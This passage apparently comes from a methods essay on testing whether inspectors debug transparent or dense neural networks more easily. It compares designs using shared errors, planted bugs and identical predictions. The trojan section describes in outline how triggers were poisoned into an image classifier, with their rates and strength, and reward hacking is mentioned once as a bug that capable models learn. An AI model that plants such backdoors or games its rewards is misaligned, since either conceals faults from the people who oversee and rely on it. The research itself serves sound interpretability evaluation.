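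| Overlap between the dense and sparse circuits | Both models succeed | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The high overlap in the first row is weak evidence that the two models use the same heads, because it depends on how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software chose among them by their position in a list that has the same order for both models. This rule tends to pick the same heads in both. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for the ten places in each model. Taking the first ten gives an overlap of 1, while drawing ten at random for each model gives about one head in common, which is an overlap of 1/19 ≈ 0.05. In the real experiment,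 changing only the tie-breaking rule cut the overlap from 0.666 to 0.028.

The groups of connections overlap barely more than the random baseline. When Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights with a different method that produced no ties at the cutoff, the overlap between heads was about 0.006, compared with 0.005 for heads chosen at random.

Low overlap is weak evidence that the models solve the same prompts in different ways, because there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in separately trained networks. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models moved information along roughly the same path through different components. High overlap can be equally misleading. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model, the groups of connections had an overlap of about 0.8, but chance alone gave at least 0.75.

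Ordinary test prompts may hide a serious bug in both models, though none of these results measure debugging. The reinforcement-trained models averaged 95.8% across the dense and 75%-sparse versions on ordinary test problems. Their average fell to 2.9% when the goal came before the hypotheses, 1.3% when the problems used new labels, and 0.5% when Sheng and Fu changed the irrelevant hypotheses. Both versions seem to depend heavily on the prompt format. An experimenter could give inspectors only prompts that both models solve and ask what change would make each model fail. The experimenter would already know several correct answers, and the inspectors would see no errors from either model that could reveal the bug.

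### Planting the same bug

An experimenter who plants a bug knows the cause of the error, so she can check whether an inspector's explanation is right. She often can't be sure with a natural error because she doesn't know its cause. In an early example from 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a bug by pairing birds with skies and dogs with bamboo forests in a network's training images. The network's accuracy on the backgrounds alone confirmed that it had learned the bug.

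In the accompanying user study, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With two types of heat map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one with misleading backgrounds. With a third type, it was 3 for both. Participants rated a model trained with wrong labels lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 across the three heat maps, but they judged it mainly by its predictions. A planted bug can also create a capability gap. In a related test, a bird-or-dog classifier had 94% test accuracy when trained on correct labels and 88% when 10% of the training labels were flipped.

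In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three misleading cues (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background) in models that assessed hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue was tied to a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

This time, 200 people rated the dog classifiers. Only some knew which kinds of cue to look for. They saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a ranking of the most influential training pictures, or the importance of named concepts.

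| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Model with planted cue, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Model with planted cue, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and saw named concepts clearly rejected the defective model. Among people who had not been warned about the cues, two of the explanations only lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The result of comparing transparent and dense models could therefore depend on what the inspectors know beforehand. If the transparent model has a concept named "hospital tag", that label may serve as a warning.

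An experimenter also needs a clean version of each model, alongside the version with the bug, to measure false alarms. In the X-ray experiments, heat maps often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model didn't use it. Suppose inspectors report a bug in 80% of the buggy transparent models and 50% of the clean ones, but in 60% of the buggy dense models and only 10% of the clean ones. They catch more of the bugs in the transparent models, but they are much better at telling buggy models from clean ones when the models are dense. This pattern could easily arise if the transparent models make more visible errors, because people lose trust in models they see make mistakes.

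Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50. A trojan is a bug in which a specific trigger causes an unexpected answer. For example, the network labelled a picture with a smiley-face patch a "bullfrog" and one with a fork a "cicada". They used triggers that people could easily recognise because they wanted to test tools that help people find bugs.

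The researchers planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes over a slightly altered set of photographs, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on pictures of one class, such as wallets. To teach the network this restriction, they also put the trigger on pictures of other classes without changing those pictures' labels.

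Most of the 16 heat-map tools tested struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, even when given pictures that contained it. Seven other tools, which build pictures that provoke a given answer, did better but still left much room for improvement.

These experiments compared inspection tools on dense networks and included no transparent model. Several newer benchmarks use language models with a known mechanism instead of a known defect. Sheng and Fu mention InterpBench (2024) and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which make it easier to test whether a method recovers the right circuit. Like circuit size, the ability to recover the right circuit may help with debugging but isn't a measure of it.

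### Did both models learn the bug?

Training a transparent and a dense model on the same contaminated data doesn't guarantee that they learn an equally strong bug. The trojans that Casper and colleagues planted differed greatly in strength within a single network:

| Type of trigger | Examples | Training pictures altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the picture | Smiley face, green star | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
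| Style of the whole picture | Jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the picture | Fork, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The everyday objects worked least well even though they had about twice as many altered examples. This may be because the network had already learned what usually surrounds a fork and had to override that knowledge.

Two architectures could differ in the same way. Heavily pruned networks tend to lose accuracy on rare cases, so a sparse model might fail to learn a trigger that appears in one picture in 3,000. If the cue is common and simple, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class, the sparse model might rely on it more than the dense one does, because it has less capacity to use subtler evidence. Idahl and colleagues therefore require verification that a model has learned a planted cue. They also want the altered data to look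 natural, which can conflict with making the cue strong.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used a check that would work for any classifier. They took inputs without the cue that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class tied to it:

strength = inputs that switch to the tied class / all inputs tested

A model counted as defective if its strength was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The check uses only the model's answers, so an experimenter can run it before anyone inspects the model's internals.

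Suppose adding a hospital tag to an X-ray switches 95% of a transparent model's answers but only 40% of a dense model's. An inspector tries the tag on ten X-rays and reports a bug if at least five answers switch. She will report a bug almost every time for the transparent model, but only about 37% of the time for the dense one. She never looked inside either model, so the difference comes entirely from the strength of the bug.

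The experimenter can try to make the bug equally strong in both models by training each architecture with several amounts of contaminated data and choosing versions with similar bug strength. But the two models then have different training data, and strength, like accuracy, is a post-treatment variable. The right comparison depends on her question, since equal contamination shows how the same bad data affect each architecture, while equal strength comes closer to isolating how much readability helps with a given bug. If she tests every version, she can plot how often inspectors find the bug against the bug's strength, with a separate curve for each architecture.

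Two models can switch answers equally often and still rely on the cue to different degrees. As in the earlier snorkel example, whether an answer switches also depends on how far ahead the true class was, so it makes sense to measure the average change in the score as well. The clean versions need the same test, since a weak model may change its answer when almost anything is added to a picture.

A planted bug is still artificial, even if its strength has been verified. Casper and colleagues caution that networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly, and they don't regard their benchmark as a sufficient test of a tool. Planting also leaves out bugs that only the more capable model could learn, such as reward hacking.

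### The same predictions with different views of the model

Differences in capability stop being a problem if both groups of inspectors see exactly the same behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their experiments with New York apartments. Participants saw a pricing formula with two or eight inputs, either with its coefficients visible or as a black box. In the first two experiments, another group saw no formula.

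The two-input and eight-input formulas were different, so the researchers had to make their predictions agree. They first fitted the two-input formula, which used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, then kept its coefficients fixed while they fitted the other six inputs of the eight-input formula. Each formula explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers then rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. This is a version of testing only on cases where both models agree.

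They also wanted two unusual apartments that both formulas overpriced by the same large amount, but with only two formulas and one neighbourhood, their data contained none. They used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, for which the predictions differed, and invented one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which the predictions agreed. The invented apartment had no true price, though the formulas clearly overvalued its bathrooms. An experimenter who needs specific shared errors may therefore have to construct them.

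The researchers judged whether people had noticed a large mistake by how far their own estimates departed from the formula's.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did a clear formula make large mistakes harder to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People first guessed the formula's prediction | Yes, for the invented apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes, for the invented apartment |
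| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the formula | No |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing, and some people saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

In the fourth experiment, people without the warning valued the apartment with three bathrooms at $1.43 million on average if they saw the coefficients and $1.32 million if they saw a black box. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The lower figures are better because the formula's price was too high.

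Before the first experiment, the researchers had expected the opposite result. Besides distraction by the coefficients, they suggest that people in the first two experiments may have stuck to their own guess of the formula's prediction. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input formula guessed more accurately, so their guesses would also have been too high for an apartment that the formula overpriced. The third experiment did not ask for that guess and had people look at every apartment before they saw the formula, which could explain why the disadvantage disappeared.

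People can notice that a price is too high without knowing why the formula produced it. The participants were members of the public using linear formulas, so trained engineers using a neural network might behave quite differently.

The design also can't show whether a transparent model is easier to debug than a dense one. If both groups are given the same transparent network but only one can see its internals, a difference between the groups would show how much seeing the internals helps. But a transparent network with hidden internals is not the same as a dense network with good inspection tools. And since both groups work with the same learned model, the experiment can't show whether a transparency constraint creates bugs, prevents them or makes them easier to repair. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left out deep networks to avoid a capability gap. They write that including deep networks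 "would have created a confound", because these often predict better than simple models.

An experimenter could train a dense and a transparent network and use only inputs on which they give the same answer. Each group would see the same predictions but a different network's internals. This keeps a real difference between the models, but the result would apply only to inputs on which they agree.

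### Realism and control

The designs differ in how realistic the bugs are and how much the experimenter controls.

| Design | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Natural errors, but probably harder than usual and more often mislabelled | Same inputs, but the causes may differ and are often unknown |
| Shared correct answers | Natural behaviour, though any bug may be hard to confirm | Same inputs and no visible errors, but possibly different mechanisms |
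| Planted bug | Often simpler and stronger than a natural bug | Known cause, and the experimenter can measure its strength in each model |
| Identical predictions | Real predictions, but no real choice between two learned models | Only the view of the model differs |

Identical predictions give the most control, but they remove the difference between transparent and dense models that the researcher wants to study. A planted bug is better for that comparison, provided the experimenter checks its strength and includes clean versions of both models. Shared errors are easy to add because they require no further training, and they can show whether a result from planted bugs also holds for natural ones. If the two results differ, the planted bug may have been too easy, or the shared errors may have been too hard or too poorly labelled for transparency to help.
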